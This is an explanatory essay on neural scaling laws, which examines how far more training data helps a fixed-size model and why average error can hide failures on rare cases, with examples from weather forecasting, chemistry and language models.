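# Does More Training Data Improve a Fixed Architecture, and When Do Rare Failures Matter More Than Average Accuracy?

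## The scaling argument and what an average error hides

Machine-learning models usually become more accurate when they learn from more examples. Even so, a model with good average accuracy can make large errors in the situations that matter most. GraphCast and FuXi, two AI models trained on decades of past weather, predicted the temperatures and winds of 2020 with smaller average errors than HRES, the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). But Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026) that HRES had smaller errors where heat, cold or wind broke a record that year.

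Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, question the comparison because each of those AI models issues a single forecast that estimates the mean of all the likely outcomes, and a mean is always milder than the most extreme outcome that went into it. HRES instead computes one possible course of the weather, extremes included. When Wessel and colleagues compared newer AI models that issue a whole spread of outcomes with ECMWF's own spread, the AI models did better, including on the record heat of 2022. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which uses another scoring method, also ranks GraphCast and FuXi above HRES on extremes in most settings. The 2020 result is therefore weak evidence that AI models as a class cannot forecast records, but good evidence that one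 set of forecasts can have a lower average error and still do worse on rare cases, which the average would not reveal.

### Models, data and error

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters is the model's size. To train the model, a computer runs the function on examples that include the right answer, measures the error, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. These examples form the training set. For a weather model, one example might pair the state of the atmosphere at one moment with its state six hours later. Developers estimate how well the model will do on new inputs by measuring its error on a test set, a separate collection of examples kept out of training. The architecture is the model's design, which includes its kinds of layers and how they connect, but not its parameter values.

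Two formulas for the average error over a test set recur throughout the literature. EUMeTrain's *Mean Absolute Error (MAE) and Root Mean Squared Error (RMSE)*, a training page for forecasters, defines the MAE as the average size of the errors, whatever their direction. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. If one forecaster misses by 2 degrees on each of five days, and another misses by 1 degree on four days and by 6 on the fifth, both have an MAE of 2, but the first has an RMSE of 2 and the second an RMSE of 2.83. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the MAE plus the variance of the error sizes, an identity that *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* uses to explain why a few outliers move the RMSE so much. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that neither measure is better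 in general, since each suits a different distribution of errors.

### Two meanings of "the same architecture"

People who say that the same architecture improves with more data may mean that the number of parameters stays fixed as the training set grows, or that engineers also enlarge the model, with more or wider layers, to match the data.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained the speech-recognition network Deep Speech 2 at several sizes. With 1.7 million parameters, its accuracy levelled off at around 170 hours of audio. With 6 million, it levelled off at around 860 hours. A version with 87 million parameters stayed close to the improving trend on much larger training sets. All three count as the same architecture, and a plot of the best network at each amount of data would show steady progress. But someone limited to the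 smallest network, perhaps because it must run on a small device, gains almost nothing from the thousandth hour of audio.

If a model stays fixed and only the number of training examples grows, how far does its error fall, and does it fall on rare cases as well as common ones? *SC3* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how well substances dissolve in different solvents, addresses the first question. Its developers trained decision-tree models and simple neural networks on seven fractions of the data, held everything else fixed, and fitted a curve that flattens out. By somewhere between 28,000 and 217,000 training rows, most of the models had nearly reached their error floor, which is the error that remains however much data of the same kind anyone adds. That floor was well above what measurement noise would explain, and the developers concluded that it came from how the models represented molecules,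 not from the amount of data.

### The scaling argument

Over a wide range of training-set sizes, the test error of many models has fallen as a power law, which means that each doubling of the data multiplies the error by roughly the same factor. The trend looks smooth across the range that researchers have measured. Proponents of scaling infer that it will continue, so more data should reduce the error by an amount that a developer can calculate in advance, without a new design. This is appealing because a laboratory can plan and budget for collecting data, whereas Hestness and colleagues complained that advances in architecture often depend on "unreliable epiphany".

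A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its amount of training data, number of parameters or training computation. The scaling exponent measures how fast the error falls. With an exponent of 0.4, ten times the data reduces the reducible error, the part above the floor, to about 40% of its previous value.

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu gave the argument its first broad empirical backing. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of data that roughly doubled in size, and found a power law in every domain. The exponent was about 0.30 for speech recognition, so doubling the data cut the error by about 19%, and halving the error took about ten times the data. For models that predict the next word of a text, the exponent was only about 0.066. Doubling the data cut their loss (the quantity that training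 minimises) by about 4%, and halving it would take almost 40,000 times the data, if the trend lasted that long. Better architectures lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, which suggests that a new architecture and more data are separate ways to gain accuracy and that neither replaces the other.

Hestness and colleagues' smooth curves, though, mostly come from increasing the model's size along with the data. For each portion of data, they searched for the network size that fitted best, and that size grew with the data. When they held a translation network at one size, its error followed a power law plus a constant, where the constant represents the error of a model that has run out of capacity.

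Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made the argument famous in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss followed power laws in model size, data and computation, and at a given size the layout of the network hardly mattered. Performance improved predictably as long as model and data grew together, but returns diminished if one stayed fixed while the other grew, a condition that popular versions of the argument tend to omit. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a performance penalty.

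After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They thought Kaplan and colleagues had underrated data, partly because every run used the same training schedule whatever the amount of text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, on a wide range of tasks for the same amount of computation. The result favoured more data, but it didn't isolate the effect of data on a fixed model, since the model size also changed by a factor of four. The work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training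 loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now train some small models far beyond it because small models are cheap to run, which again raises the question of how much more data improves a fixed model.

Recent statements of the argument are more guarded. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, accept that scale has reliably improved performance and that scaling laws help laboratories plan their spending. But they warn that the exponents can change with how a network learns and how researchers prepare the data, and that even the power-law form may be an artifact of fits with too little flexibility.

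In *AeroZoo* (2026), a neural network called Transolver learns to predict the airflow around simulated cars. More parameters or more computation change its error by only a few percent, while each doubling of the training cases, from 100 to 200 and from 200 to 400, cuts it by about 12%, which strongly supports the scaling argument. But the fitted floor, the estimated limit on how far more data can reduce the error, is only 21% below the best error so far. Two more doublings at 12% each would take the error slightly below that floor, so if the estimate is right, the gains must shrink before then. Even if the floor is at the low end of its estimated range, the 12% trend could last for fewer than four more doublings.

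### Familiar, unfamiliar and rare cases

Lavie and colleagues define generalization, the goal of training, as accurate prediction on new data from the same underlying distribution. The scaling argument is limited to such data. Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same mix of cases as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. An out-of-distribution case may still resemble training examples, as when a model trained on mostly summer days and a few winter ones is tested in January. It may also lie outside anything the training data cover. Zhang and colleagues built their weather test from these more extreme cases, counting an event as a record only if it went beyond every value in the 1979–2017 data for that place and calendar month.

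Kaplan and colleagues found that more training data also helped language models on kinds of text they had not trained on. Loss was higher on that text, but the penalty was roughly constant, so loss there fell in step with loss on familiar text. This pattern may not hold for tabular data, such as database tables. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) reports that in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance mostly improve together while training sets are small, but can diverge once they are large. A developer who checked the link at small scale might therefore rely on it at a larger scale where it no longer holds.

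A rare case, or edge case, is a kind of input that makes up a very small share of the data. A rare case can still be in-distribution, such as a disease that appears in one scan in a thousand in both training and use. Record heat was rare in the 2020 weather test, occurring in 162,751 of some 179 million combinations of place and time, or about 0.09%.

The last term is systematic failure, an error that recurs in the same direction whenever a certain kind of input appears. If a model's forecasts for very hot days are sometimes 3 degrees too high and sometimes 3 degrees too low, the errors largely cancel when averaged over a season. Averaging does not remove the error if the forecasts are always 3 degrees too low, and everyone who uses the model to plan for heat makes the same mistake. The AI models in the 2020 test showed this kind of error when they tended to underpredict hot records.

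### What the average hides

Suppose that 99.9% of the cases a model handles are common and 0.1% are rare, and that its developers retrain it on more data and compare the two versions.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Error on common cases (99.9%) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Error on rare cases (0.1%) | 20 | 30 |
| MAE over all cases | 1.019 | 0.929 |
| RMSE over all cases | 1.18 | 1.31 |

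The MAE has improved by almost 9%, and on a plot of error against data the new model would sit on a falling curve, yet the error on the rare cases has risen by half. Before retraining, the rare cases contributed only 0.02 to an average of 1.019, so a gain of 0.1 on the common cases outweighs any deterioration on the rare ones until their error reaches about 120, six times its starting value. Training that minimises an average has the same problem, since a change to the parameters that helps 999 examples a little can lower the average loss even if it does great harm to the thousandth.

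The RMSE reveals the problem in this example because squaring makes an error of 30 count as 900, but it won't always do so. If the error on the rare cases had risen from 5 to 7.5, also a 50% increase, the RMSE would have fallen from 1.01 to 0.93, and the model would have appeared to improve.

The obvious remedy is to report the rare cases separately. This is easy for record heat, because temperature archives show which readings were records, but in other fields nobody has labelled the subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) named this version of the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Scans labelled "lung cancer", for example, may include solid and subsolid tumours, some central and some peripheral, that look different and have different consequences for the patient. A model can do well on the label overall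 while missing one of these kinds. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

They tried three ways to find such subsets: labelling the finer categories before the test, searching a model's mistakes for a common feature, and letting an algorithm group similar images without labels. Labelling in advance works only for subgroups somebody has thought of, and searching the mistakes works only if there are enough of them for a pattern to appear. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy on the worst-served group is often far below the average, and that standard industry leaderboards rarely show accuracy by group.

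## What theory says about adding data to a fixed model

Researchers usually describe how a model's error depends on its size and its data with a formula of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average loss on test data, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training examples (or tokens, for a language model). Researchers estimate the other five numbers by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and finding the values that fit best. The Chinchilla team made this version standard for language models. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026, *High-Dimensional Statistics*) give the same three terms in their review and add that the fitted values depend on the architecture, the data and the training procedure.

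E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The size term, A/N^α, is the error added by having only N parameters, since even their best setting may only approximate the true relation between inputs and answers. The data term, B/D^β, is the error added by training on only D examples, which leaves the parameters some distance from that best setting.

If N stays fixed, the size term A/N^α is constant. Adding data shrinks only the data term, so the error approaches a floor of E + A/N^α. Suppose the floor is 0.15, the data term is 0.20 at 10,000 examples, and the scaling exponent β is 0.4.

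| Training examples | Data term | Total error | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.350 | |
| 100,000 | 0.080 | 0.230 | 34.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.182 | 20.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.163 | 10.5% |

The data term falls by the same factor each time, but it makes up less and less of the total error. The last nine million examples lower the error by 0.019, and infinitely many more would lower it by only another 0.013.

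A developer who had only the first two rows could easily miss the error floor. A pure power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.18 and predicts an error of 0.099 at ten million examples, well below the lowest error this model can reach. A smooth early trend is therefore poor evidence that there is no floor.

A larger model would lower the floor, but the table can't show by how much, because E and the size term are both constant while N is fixed. If E is 0.05, the size term is 0.10 and α is also 0.4, ten times the parameters would cut the size term to 0.04 and the floor to 0.09. If E were 0.14 and the size term 0.01, the larger model would barely help. Separating the two requires training models of several sizes. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, call E the hardest constant to estimate, because its value becomes clear only when the model, the data and the training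 run are all large.

The published Chinchilla fit has E at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For Chinchilla's own size and training text, the size term is about 0.08 and the data term about 0.16, for a total loss of 1.94. Unlimited text would lower that model's loss to 1.77, while doubling the text would lower it by only about 0.03. These figures are rough, since later researchers found numerical problems in the original fit.

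### What sets the error that remains

In language, E exists because text is partly unpredictable. After "she opened the", the next word might be "door", "letter" or "window", and no model can always predict which. In science, E often comes from information missing from the inputs. If the description of a molecule leaves out a property that affects solubility, two molecules can have the same description but different solubilities, and more examples in the same format won't help.

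E can also come from the labels, the answers that a model trains on. *For AI to drive science discoveries, highly reproducible data is key* (Zandonella, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Catalysis* in which four US laboratories tested the same rhodium-based catalyst, which helps turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, a step towards making fuel. Although the laboratories had agreed on their protocols beforehand, they measured different amounts of carbon monoxide and of methane, an unwanted by-product. One of the biggest reasons was how hard each laboratory shook or stirred the mixture. The results became more consistent after the teams standardised their methods further. In Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026), study co-author Robert Rioux calls it the first of its kind in heterogeneous catalysis (where the catalyst is typically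 a solid and the reactants are gases or liquids) to quantify the uncertainty between laboratories and its effect on AI models.

Zandonella's claim that a computer could not learn from four datasets with different outcomes is too strong. Suppose the laboratories report yields of 10, 12, 14 and 16 under conditions that look identical in the records. A model that minimises squared error will predict 13, with an RMSE of about 2.2. A thousand more runs from each laboratory would make the estimate of 13 more precise and would leave the RMSE at about 2.2. But if the laboratories also recorded how hard they stirred, a model could learn how stirring changes the yield. Part of E would then become learnable error, so better records can lower the error floor even when more data of the same kind can't.

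The effect of more data also depends on whether label errors are random or systematic. If measurement errors scatter evenly around the true value, a model's predictions can keep getting closer to the truth as data accumulates, even after its score against equally noisy test labels stops improving. But if every laboratory stirs a reaction too gently, the model learns the wrong yield, and a test set from the same laboratories won't show the error because its labels are wrong in the same way.

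### Scarce data and repeated passes

Researchers calibrated the three-term formula on language models that had plenty of text and were trained on most of it about once. Scientific data is often scarcer because each example may require a long simulation or an expert's time, so developers train the model on the same examples many times.

Bryant and Liu argue that the formula breaks down as D shrinks towards zero, because the data term grows without limit while a model that has learned nothing has a finite loss. For example, a model that assigns equal probability to ten categories has a loss of the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.30. The formula also implies that a larger model is always better for a given amount of data, but large models can overfit, meaning they memorise their training examples and do worse on new ones. And because the formula has only one symbol for data, it treats a million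 different examples the same as 10,000 examples seen a hundred times each.

They propose this replacement:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

D now counts only distinct examples, while T counts every example the model sees, including repeats. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which anyone can calculate before training. The quantity h sums three sources of difficulty: too few parameters, too little training, and overfitting, which grows with the model's size and shrinks with the number of distinct examples. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the loss between E and L₀. The loss is E when h is 0, halfway between the two when h is 1, and close to L₀ when h is very large. The formula reduces to the older one when h is small, overfitting is negligible, and the model sees each example once.

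Under this formula, a fixed model's loss still has a floor, because a/N^α is the only part of h that remains when data and training grow without limit. If a developer has no new data and trains for longer, the extra passes shrink b/T^β but not the overfitting term, so the loss levels off above the floor and only new examples can lower it further.

To test the formula, Bryant and Liu trained four kinds of network, varying the model's size, the number of distinct examples and the length of training. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits, sorting photographs into 100 categories, predicting the pressure of a fluid seeping through a porous material (Darcy flow), and predicting the next word in simple stories. They also refitted five published collections of language-model runs. On each of the nine datasets, they set aside roughly a tenth of the runs, either those with the most computation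 or those with the most data, and fitted their formula and five rivals to the rest. Their formula predicted the excluded runs best in 16 of the 18 comparisons. For the fluid problem at the largest data size, its typical error was about 19%, against about 47% for the three-term formula.

Holding out the largest runs was a good precaution, because a formula with eight adjustable numbers will nearly always fit known points better than one with five. Some of the comparisons still rest on few runs, though. One published collection had only 35, which left four for each test. The evidence that large models overfit more is also uneven. The fitted value of γ, which controls how much more they overfit, was zero for the fluid problem and about 0.03 for the stories, so size hardly affected overfitting there. It was about 0.11 for both image tasks and much larger for a published set of language models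 trained many times on the same text.

Bryant and Liu also calculated how a laboratory should divide a fixed budget. When they made data a thousand times more expensive relative to computation, the best plan went from about 3 passes over the data to about 1,250, with a model about 20 times smaller. These figures depend on overfitting constants chosen for illustration, but they run against the common habit of choosing the largest model available.

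Adding data to a fixed model can raise its error for a while before the error falls again, an effect called sample-wise double descent that interested many researchers around 2020. Lavie and colleagues explain it by fitting polynomial curves to noisy points. Error peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of points, because only one curve then passes through every point, and it swings wildly between them. With far more parameters than points, many curves fit, and training tends to find a gentle one. A model that starts with fewer examples than parameters can therefore reach the peak as its dataset grows. The usual remedies are to penalise large parameter values or to keep the version of the model that scored best on held-out data during training. Bryant and Liu kept the best-scoring version and saw no peak, although they say the model sizes they tried may have been too widely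 spaced to catch a narrow one.

### Why error follows a power law

The formula describes the shape of the curve but doesn't explain it. Lavie and colleagues report that the leading explanation is structure in the data. In one version, the curve depends on how many independent ways the examples can vary. Halving the gap between neighbouring examples takes twice as much data if they vary in one direction, and about a thousand times as much if they vary in ten. Another version treats knowledge as many separate pieces, some needed far more often than others. If the frequencies of the pieces follow a power law and a model learns the common ones first, the total error from the missing ones also follows a power law.

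Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the exponent from the text itself. They found that the relation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β (this β is a property of the text, separate from the β in the three-term formula). In a sample of P tokens, random fluctuations are about 1/√P, and a model cannot detect relations weaker than that, so it can use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). With n tokens of context, the uncertainty about the next token above its minimum falls as n^−γ. The reducible loss therefore falls as P^−(γ/(2β)).

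For TinyStories, a collection of short AI-written stories, they measured a γ of 0.325 and a β of 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Ten times as much text should therefore cut the reducible loss to about 65% of its previous value on the stories and about 72% on the articles. The loss curves of small transformers they trained from scratch closely matched both predictions, and they had not adjusted the theory to fit those curves.

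The result is impressive but covers a narrow range. At the largest datasets Cagnetta and colleagues used, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can take in more than 100,000. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns everything within its usable context, which they expect to be false for shallow networks. They estimated γ from trained language models because counting long sequences directly is infeasible, but several quite different architectures gave nearly the same value.

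Other work suggests that structure in the data can't fully explain scaling laws. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on networks of points. The error followed scaling laws even though the data had no power-law correlations. But when they trained on text from simpler and simpler language models, the exponents shifted steadily, so the data seems to affect the rate. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that for today's language models the exponents for training time and model size come from general features of the networks, such as the way they convert scores into probabilities and pack many features into limited space. On their account, the data and design details mostly affect the coefficients, A and B in the formula. This need not contradict Cagnetta and colleagues, who studied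 the effect of the amount of distinct text when model size and computation were not the limit.

None of this is a theory of the models people use in practice. *High-Dimensional Statistics* lists the origin of power laws, the conditions under which they break down and the sensitivity of their exponents among largely open questions. As of May 2026, Maleki and colleagues knew of no rigorous analysis that covered transformers. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) likewise finds relatively little theory on how model size, data and training steps jointly determine scaling in deep networks. Developers still have to measure the exponent and the floor for a particular model.

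### Curves that change slope

Some learning curves don't follow a single power law. A broken scaling law is a formula that joins several power laws with smooth bends, so it can describe error that falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, or even rises. Each bend adds three fitted numbers: its position, its sharpness and the change in slope. Bryant and Liu point out that these numbers come from fitting the curve, so the formula can't predict a bend beyond the data. They tested a version with two bends on the Chinchilla runs that used the most compute. Its predictions were typically off by about 7%, compared with about 2% for the plain three-term formula and under 1% for their own.

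The work on language statistics suggests one way a real bend could arise. In the Wikipedia text, the relation between tokens weakens with distance, at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. If the theory holds at larger scales, the exponent should change once there is enough text for a model to use context past 32 tokens.

In practice, a flattening curve is hard to interpret. In the worked example above, the apparent exponent drops from 0.18 to 0.10 to 0.05 across successive rows, although the true exponent of the data term is 0.4 throughout. Such a curve may be close to a floor or on a plateau before another fall. Training a larger model on the same data helps show whether model size is the limit, but it can't rule out another fall with much more data.

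### The assumption behind the formulas

All of these formulas assume that new training data comes from the same mix of cases as the test data. Bryant and Liu state that their formula predicts loss on held-out examples from the training distribution and does not cover out-of-distribution behaviour. Cagnetta and colleagues derive their exponents from the statistics of the same text they use for testing.

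The constants are specific to that mix of data. If a weather model trains on forty years of past climate and must forecast a warmer one, a curve fitted to the old climate doesn't give the error floor or the rate of improvement for the new one. More data from those forty years would lower the data term for weather like the past, but the formula gives no reason to expect the same gain on heat absent from the record.

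L is an average even when the mix stays the same, so the formula can fit very well while a few rare kinds of case improve much more slowly than the rest.

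## Why rare cases improve later than common ones

The simplest reason for this lag is that random data collection produces common cases early and rare ones late. If a kind of case makes up a fraction p of the source, one random example misses it with probability 1 − p. All of D independent examples miss it with probability (1 − p)^D, which is close to e^(−pD) when p is small. For a kind that occurs once in 100,000 cases, this gives:

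| Training examples | Expected examples of the rare kind | Chance of none | Chance of fewer than ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 46% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The last column matters because a model can rarely learn a kind of case from one example. A million examples almost certainly include the rare kind at least once, but there is nearly an even chance that they include it fewer than ten times.

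A kind of case that occurs once in 1,000 examples appears a hundredth as often as one that occurs once in 10. If a model's error on each kind depended only on the number of examples of that kind, the two learning curves would have the same shape, but the rare kind would need a hundred times as much total data to reach the same error. A developer who went from 10,000 to 100,000 examples could see the average error fall steadily while the error on the rare kind barely moved, because the larger dataset would still contain only about 100 examples of it.

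The calculation assumes that each example is an independent draw, which makes it optimistic for much scientific data. In a weather archive, a single heatwave produces similar readings across many neighbouring places and hours, so millions of readings can include only a handful of separate heatwaves of a given severity.

### Many rare kinds together

A single rare kind of case hardly affects average accuracy, but there can be so many rare kinds that together they make up a large part of what a model will encounter. The unseen share is the probability that a new case belongs to a kind that never appeared in training. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) calculated how fast this share shrinks as training data grows. They rank the kinds from most common to rarest and assume that the kind at rank k has frequency proportional to 1/k^s, with s greater than 1. Word frequencies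 in ordinary text follow a similar pattern. The closer s is to 1, the heavier the tail, meaning rare kinds make up more of the total.

A kind with frequency p is expected to appear pD times in D training examples. Kinds with pD well above 1 have almost certainly appeared, and kinds with pD well below 1 probably haven't, so the boundary lies near the rank where pD equals 1. Since p is proportional to 1/k^s at rank k, the boundary rank grows as D^(1/s). The frequencies of all kinds beyond rank k add up to an amount proportional to 1/k^(s−1), so the unseen share shrinks as D^(−(s−1)/s).

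| Frequency exponent s | Scaling exponent (s−1)/s | Unseen share left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 68% | 64 times |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 46% | 8 times |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 32% | 4 times |

When s is 1.2, a training set ten times as large contains almost seven times as many kinds, but the new ones are so rare that the unseen share falls by only about a third. An unseen share of 30% would fall to about 20% with ten times the data and to about 14% with a hundred times. The unseen share has the same form as the data term B/D^β.

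The formula treats a kind as learned after one example. Zou and colleagues also show that requiring ten examples, or any other fixed number, moves the boundary towards more common kinds but does not change the exponent.

To test the theorem, they trained a small network to reproduce whichever of 1,000 tokens it received, using between 1,000 and 100,000 training examples. For five values of s from 1.3 to 2.1, the measured exponents were within 0.03 of the predicted ones. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. With s at 1.3, even the rarest token should appear three or four times among 100,000 examples, so the network has seen nearly every token by then. But the measured exponent of 0.24 means that the error fell only about threefold over the whole range. Most of the remaining error probably came from tokens the network had seen but not yet learned, whereas the theorem attributes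 the error to unseen tokens.

The theorem also assumes that a model learns nothing about one kind of case from examples of another. The test network met this condition by design, but scientific data rarely does. A model trained on many storms over one plain may forecast storms over a similar plain well without any examples from there. The unseen share therefore measures how often a model has to extrapolate, not its error rate.

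### Rare, missing and crowded-out cases

Random sampling will eventually include even a very rare case, although it may take many examples, whereas a case that is absent from the source will never appear. A catalogue of successful chemical reactions contains no failed ones, however large it grows. Drawing more examples from a weather archive for 1979–2017 can't produce a temperature above the highest one in it. A model may still handle a missing case if it has learned a pattern that extends to it. Researchers test this by removing chosen cases from training.

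The dataset alone is often not enough to tell whether a kind of case is rare in the source or missing from it. If 100,000 examples include no case of some kind, the source may not contain that kind at all, but a kind that occurs once in 100,000 cases would also be absent from 37% of datasets that size. Telling the two apart usually requires knowing how the data was collected.

A model of fixed size also fails on some rare cases that have enough examples in the training data, because it uses its capacity for common cases instead. More data from the same mix won't fix this, because the proportion of common cases stays the same.

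### How common cases crowd out rare ones

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. Under the three-term formula, a small model's error floor can be higher than the loss a larger model reaches with finite data, so they asked what the larger model learns that the smaller one doesn't.

Huang and colleagues first built an artificial problem from 32 regression tasks, which involve predicting quantities from an input. A few tasks were common and the rest were increasingly rare. Each task depends on a list of features, which are properties of the input that help determine the answer, in decreasing order of importance. The model passes every input through one shared layer of limited width, so a model of width N can keep only N features across all tasks. The researchers proved that the best model of that width keeps the N features with the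 highest utility, which is the frequency of the task multiplied by the importance of the feature to it.

Suppose there are only two tasks, one making up 99% of the data and the other 1%, and that in both the importance of the features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of 0.99/81, or about 0.012, while the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.01. A model of width nine therefore uses its whole width on the common task. It keeps a feature that removes less than 1% of the error on the common task instead of one that would remove about 60% of the error on the rare task. It needs a width of ten to learn anything about the rare task. The ranking doesn't depend on the amount of data, so a billion more examples in the same mix wouldn't change which features the model learns.

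If the small model trained on the rare task alone, it would learn nine of that task's features. It fails on the rare task only because the common task competes for the same space.

Common and rare tasks compete during training through what Huang and colleagues call interference. The common tasks change the parameters only to the extent that the model still gets them wrong. A narrow model always has some error left on them, so they keep shifting the shared parameters. A batch that includes the rare task moves the parameters a little in its direction, and the batches that follow move them back, in what Huang and colleagues call an "update-and-forget" loop. A wide model can fit the common tasks almost completely, so their updates become weak, and what the model learned from one rare example lasts until the next one can build on it.

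To isolate the effect of forgetting, researchers withheld the rare task for a number of training steps, then supplied all the missed examples at once, which kept its overall frequency the same. With a gap of 1,280 steps, narrow models learned the task after each set of examples and forgot it before the next. Wide models retained more and built on it over training. Longer gaps reduced how much models of every width had learned by the end, but much more steeply for narrow ones. So the spacing of rare cases can change what a small model learns, even when the overall mix of data is the same.

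Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained versions of OLMo, an openly documented language model, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added two invented tasks to this text: comparing two symbols according to a hidden order, and adding two symbols the way hours add on a clock. The symbols were 100 randomly chosen tokens, so ordinary text was unlikely to teach either task. The tasks' frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples in every batch to one example in every ten batches. The researchers held out half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task to test whether a model had learned the rule or only memorised answers.

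Only the larger models learned the tasks at low frequencies, and they got both unseen examples and training examples right. The models learned the comparison task less well when its examples came in larger batches at longer intervals, with the same overall frequency. The parameter updates also showed the predicted interference. Huang and colleagues measured how closely the updates from ordinary text lined up with the direction that the comparison task required, on a scale where 0 means no overlap. The overlap averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch in the model with 20 million parameters, but averaged almost exactly 0 in the model with a billion.

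The small models probably didn't fail for lack of text, since 210 billion tokens is more than 50,000 per parameter for the smallest model, and the usual rule of thumb is 20. But the language-model runs had a fixed length, so they can't show that a small model would never learn the rare tasks. The evidence for that claim comes from the artificial problem, where training ten times longer brought no improvement, and from extending a power law to unlimited data, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may not be valid. The artificial tasks also share no features, whereas real tasks often do. A rare kind of storm that obeys the same physics as common storms takes up less additional capacity in the model than the theory assumes.

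For a model whose size doesn't grow, the theory implies that extra random data helps a rare case only if its features rank high enough for the model to keep them. Otherwise, the error on that case can stay almost as high as if the model had never trained on it, even while the average improves. Raising the rare case's share of the data changes the ranking, and Huang and colleagues suggest this may be more efficient than building a larger model. In the two-task example, raising the rare task's share from 1% to 3% moves its first feature from tenth place to sixth. The model of width nine then learns that feature and loses the common task's ninth.

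If a larger model trained on the same data does better on the rare case, the smaller one was probably neglecting it. If it doesn't, the data may contain too few examples of that case, or the answers may be noisy. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a linear model of fixed size for which some inputs have much more variable answers than others. As the training set grew, the model's predictions got closer to the true mean for each input, and its remaining failures came increasingly from a shrinking set of inputs with highly variable answers. These inputs are easy to mistake for neglected cases.

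### Facts that appear only once

A version of the coverage argument applies to language models of any size. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) considered facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone guess another person's. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model (one trained only to predict text) to give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions.

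A developer can't observe the unseen share directly but can estimate it by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data and dividing by the number of examples, D. This method goes back to Alan Turing. A fact with frequency p appears exactly once in D examples with probability Dp(1 − p)^(D−1). Adding this up over all facts and dividing by D gives the expected share of examples whose fact appears only once, which is the sum of p(1 − p)^(D−1). The unseen share is the sum of p(1 − p)^D, which is almost the same.

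A model trained to imitate text imitates how often people give a date instead of saying that they don't know. When asked for a birthday it hasn't seen in training, it therefore often guesses a date, and the guess is right about one time in 365.

Kalai and colleagues proved that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ seen-once share − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln D)/√D − δ

W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, or how far the probabilities it assigns depart from real frequencies. For birthdays, W is 364 and the second term is about half a percentage point. The third term is about 12 points with a million examples and 1.5 points with a hundred million. If the seen-once share is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million.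 The "at least 20%" figure is therefore approximately right only for very large collections.

The bound holds under several conditions:

- The correct answer to each question is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The training text contains no errors and has the same mix of questions as the test.
- The model is well calibrated, so that δ is small.

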